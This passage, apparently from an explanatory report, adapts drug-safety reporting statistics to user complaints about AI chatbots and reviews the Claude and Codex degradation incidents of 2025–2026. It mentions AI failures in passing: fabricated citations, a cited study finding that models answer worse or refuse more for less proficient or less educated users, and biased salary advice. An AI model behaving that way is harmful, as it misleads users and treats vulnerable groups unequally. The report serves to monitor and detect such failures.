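The formulas treat every report as an independent observation. If 30 of the 60 citation reports turned out to be copies of one widely shared screenshot, removing them would cut the PRR to about 1.5. Until they were removed, the confidence interval would be too high and too narrow.

Duplicates are common in drug databases. For *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide*, researchers downloaded 21.6 million records from the FDA's database and removed 3.4 million, or 16 percent, as repeats of the same case. Outsiders often can't do this. According to *Metabolic Disturbances Associated with Beta-Blocker Therapy*, users of the public website for the European Union's database can't look for duplicates because the site offers only aggregated figures.

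Reports from different people aren't always independent, either. In VigiBase, Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues found 886 reports of anhedonia, an inability to feel pleasure, with the cancer drug docetaxel, when 101 were expected. Most dated from 2018 and 2019, and 95 percent of those listed the same seven complaints, including hair loss, anxiety and "discomfort". Hardly any other reports in the database had that combination. The likely source was a single court case. Without the reports that listed all seven complaints, 67 remained, fewer than the 97 expected. If a campaign gave angry chatbot users a template for their complaints, their reports would show the same kind of repeated combination.

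The choice of what to compare a product with can create a false signal when the two products have different users. Insulin had 167 reports of stroke, compared with an expected 114, but people take insulin for diabetes, which raises the risk of stroke. When Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues kept only reports that mentioned diabetes, there were 81 reports of stroke with insulin, compared with an expected 166. The chatbot's ratio could have a similar explanation. Suppose all 1,000 reports about the new version came from people doing academic research, and older versions had 3,000 reports from such people, 180 of them about fabricated citations. Then fabricated citations made up 6 percent of researchers' reports for both the new and older versions, a ratio of 1.0.

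Narrowing the comparison can also hide a real problem. The cancer drug pembrolizumab is known to damage the heart in some patients, and VigiBase has 359 reports of heart failure with it, against an expected 152. Among reports classed as serious, the excess disappears, with 261 against an expected 291. Patients on pembrolizumab are frail, so even reports of their milder complaints tend to be classed as serious, which lowers heart failure's share of the drug's serious reports. A developer that analyses only complaints marked "severe" could likewise miss a real problem with a medical chatbot whose users mark nearly everything as severe.

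### Categories, and how many of them to test

To compare reports, an analyst must decide which ones describe the same failure. Drug regulators code side effects with a shared dictionary, MedDRA, but the choice of term can still decide the result. For the cancer treatment tisagenlecleucel, the VigiBase database has 3 reports under the exact term "respiratory tract infection" against an expected 2. Adding related terms such as pneumonia and sinusitis raises the count to 109 against an expected 83, a clear excess. Broad categories can also hide an excess. For the psoriasis drug efalizumab, nerve disorders as a group showed no clear excess, but one specific kind of nerve damage had 10 reports against an expected 2.

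Users have no standard terms for AI failures. One may call a fabricated citation a hallucination, another a lie and a third simply wrong information. A category whose use changes over time is a bigger problem than one that is consistently vague. Suppose users had been filing half of all fabricated citations under "wrong information" until the developer added a "made-up source" option to its report form, on the day it released the new version. The older versions would then have had 400 reports of fabricated citations, not 200, and the correct PRR would be 1.5. To discover this, someone would have to reread the old reports or run one classifier over all the reports, old and new.

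Some report categories include both failures and the reasons people use a product. VigiBase contains 1,707 reports that pair the drug lanadelumab with hereditary angioedema, a genetic swelling disorder, when only 0.6 would be expected. Doctors prescribe lanadelumab only for that disorder, so the high ratio is mostly due to why people take the drug. Reports about an AI tool that checks bibliographies would likewise mention fabricated citations frequently, often because the tool had caught them.

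Testing many pairs of products and failures produces false alarms by chance. A developer with 20 model versions and 50 failure categories has 1,000 pairs. Even if the versions didn't differ at all, about 25 of those pairs would have a 95 percent interval entirely above 1. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 92 drug safety studies, most of which had not dealt adequately with this problem. Analysts can use wider intervals or stricter thresholds, but they will then miss more of the weaker patterns. No correction for chance removes a false signal caused by a court case or a badly chosen comparator.

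### Do the ratios track measured risks?

Researchers have compared these ratios with risks measured in other ways and found poor agreement. Beau-Lejdstrom, Crook and colleagues (2019), in *Adverse Drug Reaction Risk Measures*, started with 150 randomly selected drugs and found six for which they could compare RORs from the FDA's database with odds ratios from randomised trials. Across 125 side effects of the six drugs, the correlation was 0.20, so differences in one measure accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in the other. The correlation was 0.78 for roflumilast, a fairly new lung drug. Reports may be more informative about new drugs, but this is weak evidence because roflumilast had the best result of only six drugs.

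Other studies have found stronger relationships. Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024), in *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, respond that such correlations tend to be inflated, especially when researchers don't correct for biases, and that they vary greatly between drugs and side effects. Rothman and colleagues hold that a well-designed ROR can estimate relative risk, while Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues say that it does not correspond to relative risk even after the corrections they recommend. They disagree about whether analysts can find comparison reports that serve as proper controls. The poor agreement with trials suggests that analysts don't find such reports in ordinary practice.

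Regulators need only a list of drug and side effect pairs worth checking. Scholl and colleagues tested the ROR for this purpose on Dutch reports of side effects that typically appeared a week or more after the patient started the drug. They counted a side effect as real if the drug's official product information listed it. Depending on the minimum number of reports and the delay, the ROR picked out 60 to 87 percent of the listed side effects, and 93 to 100 percent of the pairs it picked out were listed.

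The second range is less impressive than it looks. The published figures imply that about nine in ten of the pairs tested were on the list, so picking pairs at random would have been right about 90 percent of the time. Scholl and colleagues also acknowledge that the official information includes some effects the drug doesn't cause and omits some that it does, and that some effects may have been listed because of a high ROR. The first range is more useful because it shows that, even by this generous standard, the ROR missed between 13 and 40 percent of listed side effects.

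Comparing reports with one another has produced some well-known false alarms. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Hammad, Naylor and colleagues, 2025) describes how early analyses of reports linked statins to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease. An FDA investigation and later studies of patients found no increased risk. Analyses of reports also linked SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs, to sudden kidney injury. That signal disappeared when researchers compared them with other diabetes drugs, and later studies suggested that SGLT2 inhibitors may protect the kidneys.

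### Why regulators go back to the reports

Drug safety specialists call a ratio above the threshold a "signal of disproportionate reporting" to distinguish it from a safety signal. Before treating it as a safety signal, they check whether the side effect is already known and read the individual reports. If they still suspect the drug, they examine clinical trials, patient records, laboratory evidence and experience with similar drugs. Cutroneo and colleagues write that disproportionality rarely supports a regulatory decision on its own.

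Reading the reports can also reveal a problem that the ratio misses. VigiBase has 31 reports of unusual sensitivity to sunlight in people taking the asthma drug montelukast, fewer than the 37 expected, so no threshold for the ratio would flag it. But the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs VigiBase, identified a signal in 2009 from 16 cases in eight countries. Montelukast was the only suspected drug in 15 of them. In four cases the reaction went away after the patient stopped taking the drug, and in two of those it came back when the patient started again.

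A developer can run the chatbot equivalent of that last test in minutes. If the 60 reports include the users' prompts, it can submit each prompt many times to the new version and to an older one, and count how often each invents a source. Differences in reporting habits then don't affect the count, because the developer no longer depends on users to notice the failure. But the prompts come from conversations in which the new version had already failed, so the test doesn't give the failure rate in ordinary use and is biased against the new version. A fairer test would add prompts that led to complaints about the older version and similar prompts that nobody complained about. An outsider can do the same only while the developer still offers the older version.

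### The READUS-PV guideline

Drug databases are now open to anyone, and a disproportionality calculation takes minutes. *The REporting of A Disproportionality Analysis for DrUg Safety Signal Detection* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024) counts 40 published disproportionality analyses in 2017 and 180 in 2021. More than 75 percent of the analyses left out details readers need to understand or repeat the work, and over two-thirds of authors overstated or misread their findings, according to a companion paper, *The Reporting of a Disproportionality Analysis for Drug Safety Signal Detection* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024).

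The two papers introduce READUS-PV, a checklist for publishing these analyses. Thirty-four experts from universities, drug companies and regulators drew it up, with 32 recommendations for the body of an article and 12 for the abstract. Authors should name the database, the date they extracted the data, and the dictionary and version they used to code side effects. They should define the comparison group, explain how they grouped terms and cleaned the data, give the threshold for a signal, and say how many reports they excluded at each stage and why. They should give a confidence interval for every result, including those from alternative analyses, and describe any review of individual cases. The article must also make clear that the method alone can't prove causation or measure how often a side effect occurs.

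READUS-PV covers what authors disclose, not the quality of their analysis. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination*, a cancer drug study that follows READUS-PV, tested 79 kinds of side effect without correcting for the number of tests. The paper states this and warns that about four of its findings could be due to chance. That disclosure is useful, but it doesn't let readers identify which findings those are.

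Hammad and colleagues, who work for the drug company Takeda, welcome the checklist but write that its practical value in reducing false alarms "remains speculative". They wish its developers had tried it on already published analyses. They also want regulators, companies and academics to agree on which early findings should be published. Drug companies have an interest in fewer published alarms about their products, but the criticism of the evidence is fair. The guideline's own developers said in late 2024 that its effect on published work still needed study.

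### What AI reports would need

None of the works discussed here applies disproportionality analysis to reports about AI models. The method isn't limited to medicine, and *Facial Skincare Adverse Event Atlas and Safety Signals From openFDA Cosmetic Reports* uses it for cosmetics. But a typical complaint about a chatbot lacks most of the information the table requires.

Each report would need the exact model version, which the product would have to attach automatically because users often don't know it. Reports assigned to the wrong version tend to pull the ratio towards 1. Each report would also need a failure category whose written definition stays the same across model versions. When the definition has to change, someone must recode the old reports.

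The date of a failure matters more for chatbots than for most drugs. A new drug usually joins older ones on the market, so analysts can compare reports from the same months. A new version of a chatbot may replace the old one overnight, and then every report about the old version comes from an earlier period, when the report form, the users and the news were different. Analysts could compare reports from the same period if the developer kept the older version running for some users. If the developer also assigned users to the two versions at random, the two groups would have about the same reporting habits on average, at least until the versions themselves changed those habits.

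A developer that did this would also know how much each group used its version, so it could compare reports per conversation without needing the ratio. Disproportionality analysis is more useful to people outside the company, but they have the least data. The 93 complaints about ChatGPT that the FTC released to Gizmodo, if spread over five versions and ten kinds of failure, would average fewer than two per pair. Outsiders could do much more if developers published their in-product reports with the version, category and date, even if the conversation logs stayed private.

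## Can reports show that some users are harmed more than others?

Disproportionality analysis compares one product with others. To find out whether a single chatbot fails some users more often than others, an analyst can compare each group's share of the reports with its share of the users. If Portuguese speakers make up 10 percent of users but send 17.5 percent of the reports about wrong answers, they may be getting wrong answers more often or may be more likely to report them.

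*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for whether a group is overrepresented in the reports. The analyst chooses the groups, finds each group's share of all users, and picks a factor β. The test raises an alarm when there is strong evidence that a group's share of the reports is more than β times its share of the users. For example, if Portuguese speakers make up 10 percent of users and β is 1.5, the test raises an alarm when there is strong evidence that they send more than 15 percent of the reports.

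Such a test can expose unequal treatment that no single reporter suspects. A rejected loan applicant can report the rejection without knowing how the lender treated everyone else. The test can't detect harms that the people affected don't notice, such as a chatbot advising women to ask for lower salaries than men.

### From a share of reports to a relative risk

The report-to-incidence ratio, ρ, is the number of people who send a report divided by the number who suffered the harm. If 1,000 users suffer the harm and 50 users report it, ρ is 0.05. Unlike the reporting rate, ρ also includes mistaken and false reports, so it can be greater than 1. ρ_G is the same ratio within group G, and the relative risk, RR_G, is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate for all users.

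A group's share of reports divided by its share of users is the same as its reports per member divided by the reports per user overall. Reports per member equal the group's rate of harm times ρ_G, and reports per user equal the average rate of harm times ρ. Therefore

share of reports / share of users = RR_G × (ρ_G / ρ)

The analyst can calculate the left side but sees neither factor on the right. If the group's ratio is at most b times the average, however, and its share of reports is at least β times its share of users, then

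RR_G ≥ β / b

In an example from Dai, Gradu and colleagues, β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, so no group's ratio is more than 25 percent above the average. The relative risk is then at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4, meaning the group suffers the harm at least 40 percent more often than average.

The Portuguese speakers are also overrepresented by a factor of 1.75. What follows from that depends on b.

| Assumed b | Lowest possible relative risk |
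|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 |
| 1.25 | 1.4 |
| 1.75 | 1.0 |
| 2.5 | 0.7 |

The reports are identical in all four rows. Collecting more of them would help estimate the factor of 1.75 more precisely but would not help estimate b, because a group with twice as many failures sends the same number of reports as one that is twice as willing to report.

A b of 2.5 is plausible. Liu and colleagues found that some New York neighbourhoods report similar problems with street trees three times as quickly as others. If Portuguese speakers were three times as likely as everyone else to report a failure, they would be 2.5 times as likely as the average user, because the average includes them. They would then send 25 percent of the reports even if the chatbot failed everyone equally often.

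Differences in reporting can also hide harm. Suppose Portuguese speakers experience failures 1.6 times as often as the average user, but their report-to-incidence ratio is half the average. They would send 8 percent of the reports, less than their share of users, so the test would not flag them. In New York, reporting rates were higher in neighbourhoods with higher incomes, more college graduates and more white residents. If chatbot users behave similarly, a test based on reports could easily miss failures that mostly affect poorer or less educated people.

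Dai, Gradu and colleagues also give a formula for a group's actual rate of harm, but it needs more assumptions. Let t be how often harmed members of the group send a report and f how often unharmed members do, each divided by the average for all users. After an alarm, the group's rate of harm is at least

(β − f) / (t − f)

Suppose 0.1 percent of all users send a report, while in this group 5 percent of harmed members and 0.05 percent of unharmed members send one. Dividing the group's two rates by the overall rate gives t = 50 and f = 0.5, so an alarm at β = 1.5 implies that at least 2 percent of the group suffered the harm. If only 2.5 percent of harmed members report, the same alarm implies at least 4 percent.

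### Checking after every report

Reports arrive one at a time, and a developer who wants to learn of a problem as soon as possible has to test the data repeatedly. Each extra test adds another opportunity for a false alarm. If an ordinary test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when run once, running it at ten evenly spaced points as the data come in raises the chance of at least one to about 19 percent. An analyst who never stops checking will eventually get one.

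One of the tests that Dai, Gradu and colleagues propose avoids this by treating the evidence as winnings from a series of bets. For each group, the analyst starts with an imaginary $1 and, before each report arrives, bets that it will come from that group. If s is the group's share of users and λ is the size of the stake, between 0 and 1, the money changes as follows:

report from the group: multiply by 1 + λ(1 − βs)

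report from anyone else: multiply by 1 − λβs

For a group with 10 percent of users, a β of 2 and a stake of 0.5, the multiplier is 1.4 for a report from the group and 0.9 for any other report. If the group sends 20 percent of the reports, the bets break even on average, since 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1. The bets lose money on average if the group sends less than that, and gain an average of 10 percent per report if it sends 40 percent. The test adjusts the stake based on past reports, but sets it before each new report arrives.

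A gambler whose bets at best break even on average has at most a 10 percent chance of ever turning $1 into $10, however long the game lasts. An analyst who starts with $1 and raises the alarm on reaching $10 therefore has at most a 10 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm, even when checking after every report.

With many groups, one may reach the target by luck. The test corrects for this by multiplying the target by the number of groups. With 29 groups, the target is $290. Each group has at most a one-in-290 chance of reaching it by luck, so the chance that any of the 29 does is at most 10 percent. Going from 29 to 115 groups raises the target from $290 to $1,150, but because winnings compound, reaching it takes only about 24 percent more reports at a steady rate of growth.

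The 10 percent limit applies only to the claim that a group's share of reports is more than β times its share of users. It does not account for a wrong guess about b.

### Heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccines

COVID-19 vaccines raise the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in young men. Dai, Gradu and colleagues examined how soon reports to the US vaccine reporting system, VAERS, could have shown who was at risk. They applied the test to the myocarditis reports in the order VAERS received them, with 29 groups defined by age and sex, a β of 2 and an overall false alarm limit (α) of 0.1.

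The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and males aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Regulators did not authorise a vaccine for ages 12 to 15 until 10 May, so most of the reports behind the second alarm were presumably about boys of 16 and 17. Raising β to 3 delayed the alarms to 5 April and 15 May. An alternative test, which compares the number of reports in each group with a threshold, needed 69 reports for the older group and 530 for the younger at β = 2.

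The exact dates depend partly on the order in which reports arrived. When the researchers shuffled the reports 100 times, the betting test flagged at least one group within the first 100 reports in about 80 of the shuffles, while the counting test did so in about 20.

The rerun assumed that the analyst already knew to look for myocarditis. Dai, Gradu and colleagues suggest that case reports doctors published in early 2021 could have provided that clue. Without it, an analyst might have had to screen 100 side effects in all 29 groups, which would have raised the target to $29,000. Reaching that target would have taken about 80 percent more reports at the same rate of growth.

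The researchers estimated the group sizes by multiplying two shares, because the government data gave vaccinations by age and by sex but not by both together. If 10 percent of vaccinated people were aged 18 to 29 and half of all vaccinated people were male, this method would put men of that age at 5 percent. The estimate is too high if young men were less likely than young women to get vaccinated.

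The test also did not account for how often young men develop myocarditis without a vaccine. If they are generally more prone to it, they would be overrepresented in the reports even if the vaccines were harmless. The RotaShield investigators dealt with this problem by comparing vaccinated infants with unvaccinated ones. For myocarditis, only later studies confirmed that young men were the group most affected.

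Dai, Gradu and colleagues chose β = 2 because they guessed that people without myocarditis report it at no more than twice the average reporting rate in any group, so f is at most 2. Putting β = 2 and f = 2 into the formula gives a minimum rate of harm of zero. Under that assumption, an alarm shows only that some members of the group really had myocarditis. The rerun is better evidence that the test can quickly narrow an existing suspicion to a particular group.

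### Simulated complaints about mortgages

The second experiment shows what happens when the assumptions about reporting are wrong. Journalists at The Markup had found racial disparities in 2019 US mortgage approvals, even among applicants with similar finances. Dai, Gradu and colleagues asked whether complaints from rejected applicants could have revealed these disparities. They used 2019 data from three of the largest lenders and divided the applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted applicants as harmed if they were rejected despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio.

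Nobody had collected such complaints, so the researchers simulated them. Only rejected applicants could complain, and in two of the three scenarios their chance of complaining depended on their debts. The researchers knew the true figures for every group, so they could calculate b, which an analyst would have had to guess. The results below are averages for the betting test over 100 random orderings, with β = 1.2.

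| Who complains | Rejected applicants with healthy finances who complain | Rejected applicants with the worst finances who complain | True b for the most extreme group | Reports before first alarm | Relative risk of first group flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly those with healthy finances | 90% | 10% | 1.4 | 638 | 1.70 |
| Everyone rejected | 100% | 100% | 2.3 | 519 | 1.65 |
| Mostly those with poor finances | 10% | 90% | 2.7 | 403 | 1.65 |

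The aim was to flag groups with a relative risk of at least 1.2. A β of 1.2 guarantees this only if b is 1, and b was not 1 in any scenario. If b is 2.7, the guaranteed relative risk is only at least 0.44. Still, the groups that the test flagged first were harmed 65 to 70 percent more often than average. One reason may be that few groups had an extreme b. Even in the last scenario, 95 percent of groups had a b of about 1.8 or less.

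A wrong guess about b did cause trouble for a quicker but less strict version of the counting test. At β = 1.6, which should guarantee a relative risk of at least 1.2 if b is no more than 1.33, the first groups it flagged in the last scenario had an average relative risk of only 1.05. That was the worst result for any version of the test, and all the others averaged at least 1.47. Because these are averages, some individual runs may have flagged groups with below-average risk.

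Alarms came soonest in the last scenario, where the complaints were least informative, so a quick alarm is not a sign of severe harm. Groups with many heavily indebted applicants sent many complaints about rejections that were not the harm in question, which made those groups look overrepresented.

An analyst can guard against a large b by raising β, but this takes many more reports. At β = 1.8, the betting test needed between about 4,600 and 16,400 reports on average, depending on the scenario. Real complaints would also arrive far more slowly than in the simulation. If people complained a hundredth as often, collecting the same 638 reports would take a hundred times as long.

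### Groups of chatbot users

Language is an obvious way to group chatbot users, and a developer can usually identify it from the conversation. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three leading models of the time for accuracy, truthfulness and refusals, and found that they performed worse for users with lower English proficiency, less education or origins outside the United States. Newer models have since replaced those three, so the study is a reason to test for such differences but isn't evidence that they persist.

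Putting everyone who doesn't write in English into one group would not work well, because a test with β = 2 could never flag a group that large. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), more than half of active users mainly use a language other than English. Even if they sent every report, their share of reports would be less than twice their share of users.

Splitting the group into Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic and other speakers solves that problem, but testing small groups takes far more reports. Suppose a developer tests 20 groups with a β of 2 and an α of 0.1, and one group sends three times its share of the reports. If that group makes up 20 percent of users, the betting test needs about 65 reports in total, even with the best possible stake from the start. If it makes up 1 percent, the test needs about 2,400, far more than the FTC's 93 complaints about ChatGPT.

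The report form can also affect b. If it is available only in English, Arabic speakers may send few reports even if the chatbot serves them badly.

Groups can also be based on the product. Dai, Gradu and colleagues give the example of grouping patients by the batch of a medicine they received, which could reveal a manufacturing fault. A chatbot developer could compare reports from the phone app with those from the website, or reports about voice conversations with those about typed ones. It would know how many people used each, but b could still be large if the report button is easy to find on the website and hidden in the app.

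Developers can estimate b for each group by reviewing random conversations or planting errors in a study with volunteers. A review large enough to estimate b also measures each group's failure rate directly, so developers don't need the reports for a one-time comparison. But they could use the estimate to interpret reports between reviews, as long as reporting habits don't change much.

People outside the company often don't know each group's share of users. For age, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) gives shares of messages, not users, and covers only people with individual accounts who stated their age. Gizmodo reported that people aged 18 to 25 sent 46 percent of the messages in a 2025 study of ChatGPT. Suppose they made up 30 percent of users and sent 46 percent of the reports. Their share of reports would be about 1.5 times their share of users but equal to their share of messages.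 Young people might then experience more failures per person simply because they use the chatbot more.

OpenAI's figures on active users exclude anyone under 18, so an outsider could not use them to test whether the chatbot fails teenagers more often than adults. OpenAI also does not collect users' gender and instead infers it from first names. Each group's share of use also changes over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that people over 35 sent a growing share of messages in the first quarter of 2026. If a group grows from 20 to 25 percent of users and an analyst still uses the old figure, the group will appear overrepresented in user reports by a factor of 1.25, although nothing else has changed.

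Outsiders can collect their own data from volunteers, but volunteers are a selected group too. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) uses the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who donated them and stated their age and gender. The researchers recruited the donors through a website for paid online tasks, and two-thirds were men, so the sample can't show what share of ChatGPT's users each group makes up. Unlike complaints, though, the histories include conversations in which something went wrong and nobody complained. If donors also said which failures they had reported, researchers could compare reporting habits between groups and roughly estimate b without the company's help.

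## Does a rise in reports mean a rise in failures?

If reports about a chatbot double in a month, the chatbot may be failing twice as often. Or it may have twice as many users, the same users may have become more willing to report, or it may have attracted new users who complain more than the old ones. In the formula R = N × f × r, f rises if there are more failures per use, N rises if there is more use, and r, the reporting rate, rises in the other two cases. The invented figures below start from a month with 200 reports.

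| What changed | Conversations (N) | Failure rate (f) | Reporting rate (r) | Reports (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting month | 1,000,000 | 2% | 1% | 200 |
| More failures | 1,000,000 | 4% | 1% | 400 |
| More use | 2,000,000 | 2% | 1% | 400 |
| Users report more readily | 1,000,000 | 2% | 2% | 400 |
| Different users | 1,000,000 | 2% | 2% | 400 |
| Half the failures, easier form | 1,000,000 | 1% | 2% | 200 |

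In the "different users" row, each group's reporting rate stays the same. Programmers report 5.5 percent of the failures they encounter, and everyone else reports 0.5 percent. When programmers' share of conversations grows from 10 to 30 percent, the average reporting rate doubles from 1 to 2 percent.

In the last row, the developer has fixed half of the failures and made the report form easier to find. Failures fall from 20,000 to 10,000, but the developer still receives 200 reports and might conclude that the fixes did nothing. If it had fixed only a quarter of the failures, reports would have risen to 300. Dividing reports by conversations wouldn't reveal the improvement, because use stayed the same. The same competing explanations could apply to the rise in disempowering conversations in Claude's feedback data.

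### Publicity and the Weber effect

Stimulated reporting is a rise in reports caused by publicity, a new rule or an easier form. The reports about rofecoxib that arrived after its withdrawal were an example, since many of the heart attacks had happened before it. A chatbot developer can look for similar delays by comparing the date of each report with the date of the conversation it describes. This comparison won't detect stimulated reporting if publicity makes users more likely to report recent failures.

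Publicity doesn't always lead to more reports. In 2014 Keith Hoffman and colleagues found little sign of extra reports after most of the FDA safety alerts they examined.

Reports may also depend on how long a product has been on the market. In 1984 J.C.P. Weber described how British reports about anti-inflammatory painkillers rose until about the end of a drug's second year and then fell, even though doctors were prescribing the drug more. Doctors may stop reporting side effects that they consider well known.

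In 2004, Hartnell and Wilson found a similar rise and fall in FDA reports about such painkillers. But when Hoffman and colleagues examined 62 drugs the FDA approved between 2006 and 2010, most did not follow the pattern. A fall in reports after two years may therefore have causes other than the Weber effect. We don't know whether complaints about chatbots follow a similar pattern. If they do peak soon after a launch, comparing a new version's first month with an old version's tenth would make the new one look worse than it is.

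### A rule change in Germany

*Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* (Dubrall, Domgörgen and colleagues, 2026) found that reports per 10,000 patients with a prescription rose from 4.1 in 2012 to 5.6 in 2017, then jumped to 12.3 in 2018. Growth in patient numbers can't explain this rise, because the rate already adjusts for it. Reports of serious side effects stayed between 2.9 and 3.4 per 10,000 patients until 2020, while the number of non-serious reports grew from about 4,800 in 2012 to about 52,000 in 2020.

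The most likely cause is a European rule that made drug companies forward all non-serious reports to the EU's database. Its transition period ended in November 2017. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* (Leitzen, Dubrall and colleagues, 2021) found that reports about German children also nearly doubled in 2018, while non-serious reports about them rose 3.7-fold. Germany's two drug authorities had submitted 86 percent of the children's reports before 2018 but only 26 percent that year, as companies took over most of the reporting. Because the route that reports took changed so much just as the number of reports jumped, a sudden increase in side effects is an unlikely explanation.

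The mix of reporters changed too. Consumers sent about a tenth of German reports between 1978 and 2016, and about half between 2018 and 2021. Most of their reports described non-serious side effects, so the share of all reports describing serious ones fell from more than 70 percent in 2012 to about a quarter in 2020. Someone who looked only at that percentage might have thought drugs were becoming safer.

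The steady number of serious reports is good evidence that serious harm did not double, but not proof that it stayed the same. Serious reports fell to 2.5 per 10,000 patients in 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Dubrall and colleagues suggest that doctors had less time to report, prioritized reports about vaccines, or saw fewer patients.

### Semaglutide and suicidal thoughts

Semaglutide is a diabetes and weight-loss drug sold as Ozempic and Wegovy. In July 2023, after Iceland's regulator raised concerns, the European Medicines Agency began to review about 150 reports of suicidal thoughts and self-harm among people taking semaglutide or the related drug liraglutide. The review made headlines around the world. By then the number of users was growing quickly, and many new users took semaglutide for obesity, which often occurs with depression. More reports were therefore likely even if the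 drug did not cause suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

An analysis of the World Health Organization's database through August 2023 found a reporting odds ratio of about 1.45 for semaglutide and suicidal thoughts. That was enough to count as a signal, but publicity and the patients' higher risk of depression could each have raised the ratio.

A study of patient records, led from Case Western Reserve University and published in January 2024, instead found a lower rate of suicidal thoughts among patients taking semaglutide. Among about 240,000 Americans who were overweight or obese, 0.11 percent of those on semaglutide had suicidal thoughts recorded for the first time over six months, compared with 0.43 percent of similar patients on other weight-loss drugs. This doesn't show that semaglutide prevents suicidal thoughts, because one of the comparison drugs, bupropion, is also an antidepressant,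 and patients taking it may have had a higher risk from the start.

In April 2024 the European agency concluded that the evidence did not support a causal link. In January 2026 the FDA asked manufacturers to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts from the labels of Wegovy and similar weight-loss drugs, after reviewing placebo-controlled trials and patient records. The trials are the stronger evidence because participants were randomly assigned to receive the drug or a placebo. They provide less evidence about people with serious mental illness, whom many weight-loss trials excluded.

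### Claude in 2025: three faults at once

Users who complain that a chatbot has got worse are comparing it with how they remember it. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* (2025) reports that in late August 2025 many programmers wrote on Reddit, X and YouTube that Anthropic's Claude had become much worse at coding. One user said Claude ignored its own plan. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) says the problem at first looked like normal variation in performance.

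The users were right. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes three overlapping faults. From 5 August, about 0.8 percent of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another fault put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a third sometimes stopped a model from considering the most likely next word.

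About 30 percent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Once that happened, their next messages usually went there too. Some people therefore got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing, and both groups could describe their experience accurately.

Anthropic's tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, according to post-mortem passages quoted by Willison (2025). Complaints spiked on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

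Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, credits detailed user reports with helping engineers isolate the faults. The engineers traced the faults to particular changes in Anthropic's systems, which is much stronger evidence of a failure than the number of complaints. They suspected that the third fault also affected some Sonnet 4 requests but could not reproduce it there, and undid the change as a precaution.

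Similar complaints in August 2024 did not lead to a confirmed failure. Anthropic said then, in a statement reproduced by Willison, that it had not changed the model or the system running it and that an initial investigation had found no widespread problem. The lack of any change is stronger evidence than the investigation, because Anthropic's tests missed failures a year later.

### Codex: many small faults and one that the inquiry missed

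In autumn 2025 users complained that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had got worse around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September. OpenAI's main usage figures showed no such decline, but the company still assigned a group of engineers to test possible explanations full-time, one by one. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that they found no single large fault.

OpenAI found several smaller problems with Codex. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. When a conversation becomes too long, Codex replaces it with a summary. Tests showed that its performance dropped with each summary, and a growing share of sessions included them. A bug that made Codex switch languages in the middle of a sentence affected fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions. Users were also connecting Codex to more outside tools, while OpenAI's tests suggested that simpler setups worked best. Some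 of the decline may therefore have come from changes in how people used Codex.

The engineers ruled out other explanations by running the same tests on successive versions of the program and on two months of changes to its instructions. Users had also complained that tasks took longer, although response times had improved overall. In some conversations that users submitted, the model kept retrying a task with longer and longer time limits.

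OpenAI had also made its feedback command more detailed and encouraged people to use it, because it wanted enough reports to spot faults in particular hardware. Engineers were soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day. The reports were useful for finding faults, but nobody could compare their number with the totals from earlier weeks to see whether Codex was getting worse.

The inquiry also missed a fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the user johnzfitch, describes a security measure, first released on 1 October 2025, that removed settings some programs need to find their fast mathematical libraries. The programs used slower substitutes and gave no error message. One test calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24. On 8 January 2026, johnzfitch sent OpenAI the cause, measurements and a way to reproduce the fault, and OpenAI accepted a fix the next day. OpenAI's earlier tests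 had included the affected versions, but the fault appeared only on computers with certain setups. The fault can't explain complaints from September, before the measure was released.

### Claude again in 2026

In spring 2026, some users backed their complaints about Claude Code with measurements. Stella Laurenzo, who directs an AI group at the chipmaker AMD, said her team had analyzed 6,852 sessions and found that Claude had been reasoning less and stopping tasks early more often since February, according to Tech Newsday's *Developers report declining reliability in Anthropic’s Claude Code tool* (2026). Other users suspected that Anthropic had weakened Claude on purpose to save money or to free computing power for its Mythos model, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026).

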